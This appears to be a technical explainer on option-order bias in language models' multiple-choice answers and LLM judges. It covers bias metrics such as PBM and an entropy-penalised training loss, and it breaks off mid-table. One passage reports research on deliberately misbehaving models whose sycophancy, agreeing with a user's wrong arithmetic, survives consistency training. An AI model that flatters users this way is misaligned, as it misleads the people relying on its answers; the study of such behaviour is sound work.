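# Entropy penalties that keep a model confident while its answer-order bias is trained away

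## Option-order bias in multiple-choice answers and how it is measured

Selection bias is the tendency of a large language model's answer to a multiple-choice question to depend on an option's position or letter instead of its content. Shuffling the options quite often changes the model's answer. This matters because multiple-choice tests supply much of the evidence on what models can do, and because models now also grade other models' work by choosing between labelled candidates.

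One remedy is to train a model until its probabilities stay the same whatever order the options are in. A model can meet that goal by giving every option equal probability, but then its output is useless for choosing an answer. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, therefore trained small models for stability and added a penalty on entropy, a measure of how undecided a probability distribution is. Both parts of that objective are computed from the model's option probabilities.

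### From logits to an answer distribution

A language model reads a text and computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. For a multiple-choice question the text holds the question, then the options, each behind an option ID such as A, B, C or D, then a cue such as "Answer:". The evaluator takes the logits of the option IDs at that point and discards all the others. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If $z_j$ is the logit of the $j$-th of $n$ option IDs, its probability is

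$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{z_k}}.$$

*Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (Zhang, 2026) uses this readout, which needs a single pass through the model and no generated text. The readout gives an answer distribution, which is $n$ numbers that sum to 1. For example, logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for A to D give probabilities of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, so the model's answer is A.

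Many vocabularies have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space in front of it, and papers combine the two differently. *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options* (Choi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adds their logits, while *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) adds their probabilities. Adding logits multiplies the underlying weights, so an ID gets a low score if either of its forms is improbable. The choice therefore affects any bias computed from the resulting distribution. Because that distribution covers only the option IDs, it also doesn't show how much probability the model puts on other tokens. A model that puts 2% of its probability on the four letters and 98% elsewhere still gets an answer distribution that sums to 1.

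The entropy of an answer distribution is

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \log p_j .$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options have the same probability. With natural logarithms, the maximum is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ for two options and $\log 4 \approx 1.386$ for four. A two-option split of 0.9 to 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325. With four options, the distribution in the example above has an entropy of 1.05, and a distribution with 0.97 on one option and 0.01 on each of the others has an entropy of 0.17. Entropy depends only on how the probability is spread, so this last value is the same whether the 0.97 is on the right answer or a wrong one.

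### Position and option ID

Selection bias can arise because a model favors options in a certain position, such as first or last, or because it favors a certain symbol wherever it appears. Ordinary questions always list A first, so these two tendencies can't be distinguished by testing a single ordering. In *PageRecall* (2026), a literature question-answering system answered D on 22 of 50 four-option questions, about twice the rate expected by chance, but D was also always the last option, so the result could reflect either tendency.

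Separating a model's preference for a position from its preference for a letter requires slightly unnatural prompts. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, ran two tests. The first reversed the letters and left the contents in place. The second reversed the order of the options but let each content keep its letter. A model that picks by position changes its answer only in the second test, and a model that picks by letter changes it only in the first. On Winogrande, a commonsense test with two options per question, Llama-2-7B changed its answer on 4% of questions when the letters were reversed and on 97% when the order was, so it was picking almost purely by position. Llama-2-13B changed its answer on 89% and 4% of questions, respectively, so it was picking by letter.

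A contrast like that, within one model family and on one dataset, helps explain why researchers have not agreed on which habit dominates. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, blamed mainly the letters. When they deleted the option IDs and had gpt-3.5-turbo write out its chosen option, the imbalance between answer positions on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, fell from 5.5 to 1.0 on the RStd metric defined below. Shuffling the IDs left it at 5.1. But deleting the IDs also changes the task from naming a letter to producing a text, and for some models (Llama-2-70B on MMLU among them) the bias rose slightly. Wei and colleagues found PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 more sensitive to order than to letters in 17 of 18 comparisons. *GYROval* (2026) still lists the question as contested. The answer most likely depends on the model and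 the task. The distinction may not matter much for debiasing, because reordering the contents under a fixed A, B, C, D changes each content's position and letter together. A model that keeps choosing the same content under every reordering has neither habit strongly enough to affect its answers.

Recent measurements find both position bias and option-ID bias. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested for position bias in a Qwen vision-language model choosing the best of several images for a prompt. Even with the letters replaced by arbitrary two-character codes that don't suggest an order, the model chose the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% if it had chosen evenly across positions. To measure option-ID bias, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SystemOneBias*, kept the options in place and replaced the letters with numerals or reversed the letters. Five general-purpose vision-language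 models changed their answers in 14.06% of cases on average. Reordering the options under fixed letters, which mixes the two biases, changed 21.37% of answers.

Accuracy can hide this bias. One of those five models, Qwen3.8-27B, changed 24.19% of its answers when the options were reordered, but its accuracy fell by only 0.21% because almost as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

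Option-order bias is smaller in larger models, but it persists in frontier models and remains serious in the small ones that people fine-tune and run cheaply. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to every MMLU question under A, then repeated the test for each other letter, and recorded the accuracy gap between the best and worst placements. With direct answers and no worked examples, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut DeepSeek-V4's gap to 1.5 points but left GPT-5.2's at 3.6. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points even with the reasoning prompt.

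It also remains serious when models grade other models. In this arrangement, known as LLM-as-a-judge, a model sees two candidate responses and names the better one, which is a two-option question. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) put 1,200 pairs before each of four judges in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses a gentler measure, the distance between slot A's share of wins and one half, and gets 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen3 8B. (Gentler because a judge that leans to the first slot on half the pairs and to the second on the other half would score zero on it, while reversing its verdict every time.)

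In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report that Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 59.6% as a judge on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot responses. It gave the same verdict in both orders of the responses on only 25.2% of pairs, and the right verdict in both on 22.2%. On the other 74.8% it chose the same slot twice, so it was right once and wrong once, regardless of the responses' content. Those pairs contribute 37.4 of the 59.6 points, so nearly two thirds of the judge's apparent accuracy comes from pairs where the verdict depended on order rather than content. Developers also use such verdicts to build datasets and train other models, and Zheng, Yuan and colleagues warn that the errors can grow in the process.

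### Four metrics

The four metrics below differ in whether they need labels (the correct answers), how many orderings they use, and whether they can be differentiated during training. $P_\pi(o_i)$ is the probability that a model gives to option content $o_i$ in ordering $\pi$, whichever letter it appears under.

The standard deviation of recalls, or RStd, comes from Zheng, Zhou and colleagues. The recall $r_i$ of option ID $i$ is the share of questions with their correct answer under $i$ that the model gets right. With $\bar r$ as the mean recall,

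$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)^2}.$$

An unbiased model should do equally well whether the correct answer is under A or D. When Zheng, Zhou and colleagues moved every correct MMLU answer to each letter in turn, llama-30B scored 68.2% with the answers at A, 54.1% at B, 50.1% at C and 41.2% at D. Treating these figures as recalls gives an RStd, the standard deviation of recall across letters, of 9.7 points. The metric needs labeled answers and uses only the dataset's original ordering. It also assumes that correct answers are placed randomly, as *Look at the Text* (2024) points out. If questions with the answer at D happened to be harder, recall would differ between letters even for an unbiased model.

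Choi and colleagues proposed the choice Kullback–Leibler divergence, or CKLD, which compares two sets of frequencies. Let $p_i$ be the share of questions whose correct answer has ID $i$, and $q_i$ the share on which the model answers $i$. Then

$$\text{CKLD} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

CKLD is zero when the model uses each letter as often as the answer key does. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the answer shares that Wei and colleagues list give a CKLD of about 0.01 for GPT-3.5 and 0.15 for Llama-2-70B, which answered A on only 7% of questions, though A was correct on 23%. Llama-2-7B never answered D, which makes its CKLD infinite unless the shares are smoothed. Computing CKLD requires only the share of correct answers at each letter and the model's answers under one ordering of the options. A low value is weak evidence that the model's answers would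 stay the same if the options were reordered, because a model that guessed at random in the right proportions would also score zero.

Neither metric asks the same question twice. The fluctuation rate does. Wei and colleagues defined it for each of their reversals. In the version that Guda and colleagues adopted, the contents run in reverse under fixed option IDs:

$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_i P_{\pi}(o_i) \neq \arg\max_i P_{\text{rev}(\pi)}(o_i)\right],$$

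where $N$ is the number of questions and the bracket counts 1 whenever the top content differs between the two orderings. It needs no labels. (Guda and colleagues several times count it among the metrics that do, but elsewhere they call it label-free, and their formula and their own comparison table both bear out the second description.) Two orderings are few, though. Reversing a list of five leaves the third option where it was, so a model that answers C to everything has a fluctuation rate of zero. The rate is also blind to the size of a change: a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 in the probability of the top answer counts for nothing, and a slip from 0.51 to 0.49 between two options counts in full.

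The permutation bias metric, or PBM, is Guda and colleagues' own. For one question it is the variance of each content's probability over all $n!$ orderings, averaged over the contents:

$$\text{PBM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left(P_\pi(o_i)-\bar P(o_i)\right)^2, \qquad \bar P(o_i)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_\pi P_\pi(o_i).$$

The averaged distribution consists of the values $\bar P(o_i)$, each the mean probability the model assigns to an option's content across all arrangements. Averaging PBM over questions gives the value for a dataset and requires no labels.

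| Metric | Needs correct answers | Orderings per question | Differentiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| RStd | yes | 1 | no |
| CKLD | yes, their proportions | 1 | no, since it counts top answers |
| Fluctuation rate | no | 2 | no |
| PBM | no | all $n!$, or a sample | yes |

### What a PBM value means

PBM measures how far answer probabilities move when the options are reordered, whereas the fluctuation rate measures only whether the top answer changes. Suppose a question has two answer contents, X and Y, and the model gives X a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. These values have a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.0225. Y's probabilities, 0.1 and 0.4, have the same variance, so the PBM is 0.0225. X is the top answer both times, so the fluctuation rate does not reflect this shift. If the probabilities of X were instead 0.55 and 0.45, the top answer would change,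 but the PBM would be only 0.0025, a ninth of the earlier value.

Real models show the same disagreement. On ARC-Challenge, Guda and colleagues measured a PBM of roughly 0.03 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.009 for Llama-3.2-3B, so by that measure Llama is about three times steadier. But reversing the option order changed Qwen's top answer on 20% of questions and Llama's on 52%. Llama's probabilities were presumably so close together that small shifts changed its top answer.

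PBM also has a ceiling, and a raw value is hard to read without it. Consider a model that always answers A with certainty. A given content $o_i$ then has probability 1 in the orderings that place it under A and 0 in all the others. Of the $n!$ orderings, $(n-1)!$ place it there, a fraction of $1/n$. The variance of a quantity that is 1 with frequency $1/n$ and 0 otherwise is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)=\frac{n-1}{n^2},$$

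and since this holds for every content, it is also the average. No model can score higher. Expanding the variance gives

$$\text{PBM} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1}{n!}\sum_\pi\sum_i P_\pi(o_i)^2-\sum_i \bar P(o_i)^2\right].$$

Within each ordering, the squared probabilities sum to at most 1, with equality only when the model is certain. The squares of the averaged distribution sum to at least $1/n$, with equality only when that distribution is uniform. The bracket is therefore at most $1-1/n$. A model reaches this maximum only when it is certain in every ordering and chooses each answer's content equally often across orderings, as happens when it always picks the same letter.

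The maximum PBM is 0.25 for two options, 0.1875 for four and about 0.109 for eight, so values from tests with different numbers of options need rescaling before they are compared. Qwen2.5-3B had a PBM of 0.058 on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, which is 31% of the maximum. On QASC, a science test with eight options, it had 0.011, or 10%. Guda and colleagues found the highest values on MedMCQA, where their models were also least accurate. Choi and colleagues found that letter choices were most uneven among questions that models got wrong. Both findings fit the explanation that a slight preference for a position or letter decides the answer when the content gives a model little reason to choose.

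### From metric to training loss

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how a tiny change in each weight would affect a loss and then adjusts the weights to lower it. Gradient descent can't minimize the fluctuation rate directly. A tiny change in the logits almost always leaves the top answer unchanged, so the slope is zero, and the rate jumps at the rare points where the answer flips. RStd and CKLD have the same problem because they also count top answers. PBM avoids it because it consists of softmaxes, averages and squares, which all vary smoothly with the logits. In the example of X and Y, PBM equals a quarter of the squared difference between X's two probabilities. Its slope is 0.15 with respect to the 0.9 and −0.15 with respect to the 0.6, so gradient descent lowers the first and raises the second until they are equal.

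The loss also needs no labeled answers, because the target for each ordering is the model's own distribution averaged over orderings. Averaging over every ordering can take a lot of computation, since a four-option question has 24 orderings and an eight-option question has 40,320. Guda and colleagues sample at most 24. Without labels, the loss doesn't reward the model for being right or even for favoring any option, so a model that gives each of the $n$ options probability $1/n$ in every ordering has zero loss.

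## Why a model that spreads its probability evenly counts as unbiased

A uniform answer is only one of many that bring PBM to zero. For a single question, PBM averages variances, which can't be negative, so it is zero only if every content keeps the same probability in every ordering:

$$\text{PBM}=0 \iff P_\pi(o_i)=q_i \ \text{ for every ordering } \pi \text{ and every content } o_i .$$

The $q_i$ can be any non-negative numbers that sum to 1. A model that puts 0.97 on the same answer in all 24 orderings of a four-option question has a PBM of zero, whether that answer is right or wrong. The zero-bias distributions fill a tetrahedron, with complete certainty in one answer at each corner and the uniform distribution at the center.

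PBM is equally low throughout that tetrahedron, and its slope there is zero, so gradient descent on PBM alone stops once it reaches the tetrahedron. The point where it stops depends on where the model started and on which changes to its weights are easy to make.

Other label-free training methods share this property. The variance of a quantity is half the mean squared difference between two independent draws of it, so PBM also measures how far apart a model's answers are under two random orderings:

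$$\text{PBM}=\frac{1}{2n}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\pi'}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(P_\pi(o_i)-P_{\pi'}(o_i)\right)^2 .$$

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, define the general consistency loss as the expected distance between a model's outputs under two perturbations of the same input. This loss doesn't penalize any behavior, good or bad, that the perturbations leave unchanged. They tried seven consistency methods on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Sycophancy, here agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic, fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

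Models do settle on stable wrong answers in practice. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) tested 41 models and combined each ordering of the options with its reverse by multiplying the two probabilities the model gave each option's content. On benchmarks with at least three options, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, and the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation of the options rose by 6.2 points.

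### A content score and a position offset

A small model of the logits helps to show why training might head for the uniform distribution in particular. Suppose that the logit of content $o_i$ at position $j$ is

$$z = s_i + b_j .$$

The content score $s_i$ moves with the content when the answers are reordered. The position offset $b_j$ stays with the slot and includes any preference the model has for the letter printed there. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues based their debiasing method, PriDe, on the same assumption. They write the observed probability as a prior over option IDs times a belief about the contents, rescaled to sum to 1. Taking logarithms turns that product into the sum above.

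The model's probabilities depend only on differences between logits. With two contents X and Y, let $c$ be the content gap (X's score minus Y's) and $d$ the position gap (the first slot's offset minus the second's). X's logit exceeds Y's by $c+d$ when X comes first and by $c-d$ when it comes second. X's probability is therefore $\sigma(c+d)$ in the first order and $\sigma(c-d)$ in the second, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, use the same equations for models that grade pairs of responses, and point out that a single order reveals only the two gaps combined. With both orders we can calculate each gap, because $c$ is half the sum of the two logit differences and $d$ is half their difference.

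In a question that Ok and colleagues print in full, an offset outweighs a content score. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, had to name the type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. It answered A in all four rotations. When "heat" was at B, C or D, it had a probability of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and the option at A had 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68. In the simple model, A's position advantage exceeded heat's content advantage by about 0.24, 0.24 and 0.75 logits.

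(The simple model is too simple in at least one way if the offsets are the same for every question. Removing them would then end all the flips. Ok and colleagues estimated one set of letter preferences for each model and benchmark and divided it out, and the share of questions whose answer changed with the ordering hardly moved. Offsets that vary from question to question would explain this, though so would errors in the estimate.)

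With a content gap of 1 and a position gap of 2, X has a probability of $\sigma(3)=0.953$ when it comes first and $\sigma(-1)=0.269$ when it comes second. PBM is a quarter of the squared difference, 0.117, or 47% of the two-option maximum. The model picks whichever content comes first. X's probability averaged over both orderings is still 0.611, so the model prefers X's content, but the position gap overrides that preference when X comes second.

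The desired fix would remove the position gap. X would then have a probability of $\sigma(1)=0.731$ in both orderings, and PBM would be zero.

Dividing every logit by ten lowers PBM almost as much. The gaps become 0.1 and 0.2, X's probabilities become 0.574 and 0.475, and PBM falls by about 98%, to 0.0025. But the model still picks whichever content comes first, and X's average probability drops from 0.611 to 0.525. The top answer in each ordering stays the same, so accuracy, the fluctuation rate, RStd and CKLD don't change. Of the measures covered so far, only PBM and entropy change, and by PBM the model looks much less biased.

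### When shrinking the logits is the easy route

Multiplying all logits by a factor $t$ gives

$$\text{PBM}(t)=\tfrac14\left[\sigma\big(t(c+d)\big)-\sigma\big(t(c-d)\big)\right]^2 .$$

What happens next depends on which gap is larger.

| Factor $t$ on all logits | PBM, content gap 1 and position gap 2 | PBM, content gap 2 and position gap 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0006 |
| 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.0095 |
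| 1 | 0.117 | 0.0123 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.0034 |
| very large | approaches 0.25 | approaches 0 |

If position outweighs content, $c-d$ is negative. Larger logits then push X's two probabilities towards 1 and 0, and smaller logits bring them together, so sharpening always raises PBM and shrinking always lowers it. If content outweighs position, X leads in both orderings, and enough sharpening pushes both probabilities towards 1. A large enough change in either direction therefore lowers PBM. In the right-hand column, PBM peaks at a factor of about 0.83, so gradient descent on PBM from a factor of 1 will sharpen the model.

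A training set mixes both kinds of question, and the position-dominated ones have more influence. At a factor of 1, the slope of PBM is about 17 times steeper for them than for the other kind, so if all logits had to shrink or grow together, one position-dominated question would outweigh sixteen of the others. Many questions are position-dominated for small models. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026) showed 1,200 four-option questions to two Qwen3 models in eight orders each. The model with 0.6 billion parameters changed its answer at least once on 77% of the questions, and the one with 1.7 billion on 55%. Ok and colleagues found that the two leading options tend to be close on such questions. Given one question whose answer flips and one whose answer doesn't, the flipping question had the smaller gap about 85% of the time.

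The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the logits scale together. If training could adjust the two gaps independently, raw PBM would not flatten the distribution. For a fixed position gap, PBM falls as the content gap grows, because X's two probabilities both move away from the steep middle of the curve. In the example with gaps of 1 and 2, the slope of PBM is −0.052 for the content gap and +0.083 for the position gap, so gradient descent would make the desired changes, widening the content gap and narrowing the position gap.

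Whether a real network flattens its probabilities therefore depends on how easily its weights can separate content from position. Shrinking the logits reduces the bias whatever the position offset is, while removing the offset requires computing it, possibly for each question. So flattening is a plausible shortcut for a small, brief fine-tuning run, though the algebra doesn't make it inevitable.

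### The logarithm adds a pull of its own

Guda and colleagues train on a version of PBM that replaces each probability with its logarithm. A probability close to 0 or 1 barely changes with its logit, so raw PBM gives a confident model gradients too weak to learn much from, whereas the logarithm of a small probability still responds to the logit. Unfortunately, taking logarithms also changes which distributions look stable.

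Suppose the offsets are small and fixed, with variance $v$ across positions. To a first approximation, an ordering changes a content's log-probability by that content's offset minus the average of all offsets weighted by the model's probabilities.

For a flat distribution, the weighted average is the same in every ordering. Each log-probability varies only with its own offset, so its variance is $v$.

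When a distribution is very confident, nearly all the weight is on the favorite, so the weighted average is the favorite's offset and the favorite's log-probability doesn't move. The log-probability of each other content moves by the difference between its offset and the favorite's. That difference has a variance of $2v\,n/(n-1)$ because two contents can't occupy the same slot. The average variance over all $n$ contents, counting the favorite's as zero, is $2v$.

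Between those extremes, with $q_i$ as the answer distribution in the absence of any offsets, the average variance of the log-probabilities is approximately

$$v\,\frac{n}{n-1}\left(1-\frac{2}{n}+\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^2\right).$$

The last sum grows from $1/n$ for a uniform distribution to 1 for a certain one. The log form is thus twice as large for a confident answer as for a flat one, with any number of options, although the position offsets are identical. A model can halve this loss without touching its position bias, just by losing its preference between the contents. (Guda and colleagues measure distance from the logarithm of the mean probability instead of the mean of the logarithms. For small offsets the two agree.)

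Raw PBM instead favors confident distributions. Under the same small offsets, it is about $v/n^2$ for a flat distribution and close to zero for a confident one. With two options and a position gap of 0.2, raw PBM falls from 0.0025 towards zero as the content gap grows from zero, while the log variance rises from 0.010 towards 0.020.

The two forms can move in opposite directions after the same change. With a content gap of 2 and a position gap of 1, doubling all the logits cuts raw PBM from 0.0123 to 0.0034 but raises the log variance from 0.39 to 1.88. The log variance rises because of the losing option, Y, whose probability after the doubling is 0.0025 in one ordering and 0.119 in the other. The difference is modest, but the ratio is 48-fold, and logarithms measure ratios. In the two-option model, sharpening always raises the log variance and shrinking the logits always lowers it, whichever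 gap is larger. Taking logarithms therefore stops a model from reducing its measured bias by sharpening, which raw PBM allows, but it adds to the need for something like an entropy penalty to counter the incentive to shrink the logits.

### Telling collapse from its lookalikes

As a model's logits are flattened towards zero, its distribution collapses to uniform and it gradually loses the preferences it had about content. Such preferences often exist even where the answers look like pure position habit. Khan and colleagues stored the weights of the smaller Qwen3 model in only 4 bits each, which badly damaged it. On a question about what would be useful at home in a power failure, the damaged model chose slot A in all four rotations, but the average of its four distributions still put the right answer (flashlights and extra batteries) ahead, by 0.38 to 0.24. Over all the questions, averaging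 four rotations raised its accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8%.

The table gives approximate values for idealized models on four-option questions, with correct answers placed at random.

| Behavior | PBM | Fluctuation rate | RStd | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly uniform, remaining differences random | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | near 1.386 on every question |
| Nearly uniform, slight lean to A | 0 | 1 | 43 points | near 1.386 on every question |
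| Certain, always A | 0.1875 | 1 | 43 points | 0 |
| Certain, always the longest option | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undecided only where content gives no reason to choose | 0 | up to 0.75 on those questions, otherwise 0 | 0 | high on those questions only |

**Warranted uncertainty** is the hardest of these to separate from collapse, because the two can be identical on a single question. If X and Y are equally good and the position gap is 2, a biased model gives 0.88 to whichever comes first. Correctly repairing this to an even split raises entropy from 0.365 to the maximum of 0.693. Some rise in entropy is normal even when there is a real preference. In the example with a preference gap of 1 and a position gap of 2, removing the position gap completely raises mean entropy from 0.387 to 0.582.

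*The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (Liu, Wang and He, 2025) compared single prompts with averages over shuffled prompts as GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL picked true descriptions of images. When a model's average confidence was lower, a single prompt distorted its measured uncertainty more and was more likely to make it look overconfident. Debiasing should therefore make a model look less sure on questions where its average confidence is low. If entropy also rises on questions where the averaged distribution had a clear favorite before training, collapse is the better diagnosis.

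Some questions have several valid answers, which complicates the diagnosis further. Liu and colleagues split entropy into a part that comes from hesitating between valid answers and a part that comes from failing to tell valid answers from invalid ones. Separating the two parts requires labels. If two of four options are valid, dividing the probability evenly between those two gives an entropy of 0.693, all of it from hesitating between valid answers. A uniform distribution over all four options has an entropy of 1.386, of which 1.04 comes from failing to tell valid answers from invalid ones.

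*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) uses a measure that subtracts the log-probability of the right answer from that of the strongest wrong one. The result is well above zero for a confidently wrong model, well below zero for a confidently right one and exactly zero for a uniform one. The paper also divides entropy by $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of options, so that a uniform model always scores 1.

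The same ambiguity arises with judges that give verdicts instead of probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a judge must choose A or B, its verdicts are compatible with any proportion of real ties below 100%. Allowing "Equal" as an answer lets the judge report ties, but it also lets the judge be perfectly consistent by always answering "Equal", which is a discrete version of the uniform shortcut. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* therefore counts pairs with a consistent winner separately from pairs judged "Equal" in both orders. Its "Equal" verdicts seem at least partly warranted, because the judges gave them to pairs of summaries that were more alike than the pairs for which they picked a winner.

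If a confident model always chooses the same letter, the bias is easy to detect because PBM reaches its maximum. A nearly uniform model that leans slightly toward A also chooses A every time, but its PBM is close to zero, so only metrics based on the top answer detect the bias. An exactly uniform model may also always choose one letter, depending on how ties are broken. Ok and colleagues break ties in favor of the earlier letter, so under their rule a model with no preference answers A every time.

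Slot skew, which measures how unevenly a model spreads its answers across the answer slots, can distinguish a letter habit from guessing, but the flip rate cannot. Slot skew is 0 for evenly spread answers and 0.75 for a model stuck on one slot. Khan and colleagues measure flips by comparing one order from a set of four rotations with one from the reversed set. A random guesser changes its answer in 75% of these comparisons, and so does a model that always answers A, because the same content sits at A in a quarter of the pairs. Two badly damaged versions of the smaller Qwen3 model had similar flip rates, 0.750 and 0.742, and accuracy close to chance, but their slot skews were 0.62 and 0.24.

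Llama-3.2-3B had a low PBM but frequent flips on ARC-Challenge, and it showed the same pattern on MedMCQA after Guda and colleagues fine-tuned it with the entropy penalty. Its PBM on MedMCQA rounded to 0.0000, yet reversing the options still changed its top answer on 21% of questions. Even if all the remaining variation in probability was on those questions, the probability of a given answer's content typically varied there by only about 1.5 percentage points, so the leading options must have been almost equally probable.

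A model that follows a fixed content rule, such as always choosing the longest option, passes every test of order bias. Reordering the options doesn't change which one the rule favors, so PBM and the fluctuation rate are zero. Entropy is also zero if the model applies the rule with certainty. In the simple model, a preference for length is part of the content score, so shuffling the options cannot separate it from the rest of that score.

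LLM judges have this kind of tendency. In the same study of summaries, the longer one won about 74% of the decided comparisons. After the researchers held all summaries to a fixed share of the article's length, the longer one won 57%. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) models a verdict as depending on quality, attributes such as verbosity, and the slot. Showing both orders separates the slot's effect from quality, but a response is equally verbose in either slot, so verbosity needs its own measured term.

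For multiple-choice questions, the direct check is accuracy. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues report how often a model makes its most common choice across 24 orderings and whether that choice is right. A model that always picks the longest option gets a perfect score on the first measure, but on the second it scores only the share of questions whose longest option is correct.

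## How the entropy penalty works

To prevent collapse to uniform, Guda and colleagues make indecision cost something. For each question they minimize

$$\text{Loss}=B_{\log}+\lambda H .$$

$B_{\log}$ is the logarithmic version of PBM, $H$ is the entropy of the answer distributions, and $\lambda$ is a positive weight the experimenter chooses before training. A model that spreads its probability evenly still has no bias, but it has the highest possible entropy and so receives the largest penalty. A model that picks the same content with certainty in every ordering has a loss of zero.

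### The two terms

In the notation used so far, the paper prints the terms as

$$B_{\log}=\sum_{\pi}\left(\log P_\pi(o_i)-\log \bar P(o_i)\right)^2,\qquad H=-\sum_{\pi}\sum_{i}P_\pi(o_i)\log P_\pi(o_i).$$

The bias term squares the logarithm of the ratio of a content's probability in one ordering to its mean probability. A probability that is half or twice the mean adds $(\log 2)^2\approx 0.48$, whether the mean is 0.4 or 0.004.

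The bias formula is incomplete, because it has a different value for each content $o_i$ and no sum over $i$. PBM averages over the contents, so averaging is the natural reading, and the calculations below assume it. Summing would make the bias term $n$ times larger, which has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by $n$. For four options, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 with a sum is equivalent to 0.025 with an average, so anyone reproducing the method has to settle this first. The number of orderings doesn't affect the balance, since both terms add up over them. (Below, both terms are means over orderings.)

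The printed formula also differs from a variance because it measures distances from the logarithm of the mean probability rather than from the mean of the logarithms. It equals the variance plus the squared gap between those two points, so it is never smaller than the variance. Both are zero only if the probability never changes. In the earlier example with a content gap of 1 and a position gap of 2, the variance of the log-probabilities is 1.14 and the printed formula gives 1.42.

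The entropy term treats each ordering separately. It is zero whether the model is certain of the same content in every ordering or certain of option A in every ordering, so consistency has to come entirely from the bias term.

Guda and colleagues report good results with $\lambda=0.1$ and leave a fuller study of the weight to others. In the same example, this weight makes the entropy term 0.039, less than 3% of the total. With raw PBM instead of the logarithmic form, the entropy term would be a quarter of the total. A value of $\lambda$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the form of the bias term.

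### Similar names, opposite signs

The plus sign in front of $\lambda H$ is easy to get wrong, because much of the earlier literature has a minus there. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, trained classifiers and language models on labeled data with the loss

$$-\log p(y\mid x)-\beta H ,$$

and called the second part a confidence penalty. Subtracting entropy rewards the model for being less sure. They wanted that because a network that puts all its probability on one class for every training example has often overfitted, meaning that it has learned accidents of the training data. A confidence penalty thus lowers confidence, and an entropy penalty raises it.

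Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, write the confidence penalty as a distance from the uniform distribution $u$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)=\log n-H(p).$$

Pereyra and colleagues' loss penalizes this distance, and Guda and colleagues' loss rewards it. Specialists confuse the conventions too. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024), a set of university course notes, describes the confidence penalty as adding $H$ to the loss to encourage high entropy. Because training minimizes the loss, adding $H$ encourages low entropy.

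Raising entropy can also remove bias, if the bias takes a different form. *ALBAR* (Fioresi, Dave and Shah, 2025) deals with models that recognize actions in video but often go by the scenery, so that they label someone throwing a frisbee on a soccer field as playing soccer. The researchers repeated a single frame to make a clip without motion, and trained the model to get the action wrong on such clips. The model did this by naming some other action with high confidence. The researchers therefore added a term that raises entropy on the motionless clips, to push the model toward giving every action the same probability when it has only a still image to go by.

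The closest recent relative of Guda and colleagues' method also penalizes entropy, but it uses labeled data. In *Entropy Regularization*, Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) fine-tuned language models on worked solutions to math and coding problems. The usual loss depends only on the probability of the demonstrated solution, so two models can have equal losses even if one puts far more of its remaining probability on wrong solutions. Penalizing entropy discourages the model from spreading out that remaining probability. The demonstrations show which solutions the model should be confident in, while nothing in Guda and colleagues' loss indicates which answers deserve confidence.

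| Work | Entropy in the minimized loss | Effect on confidence | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guda and colleagues | added, for every ordering | raises it | prevent collapse to uniform |
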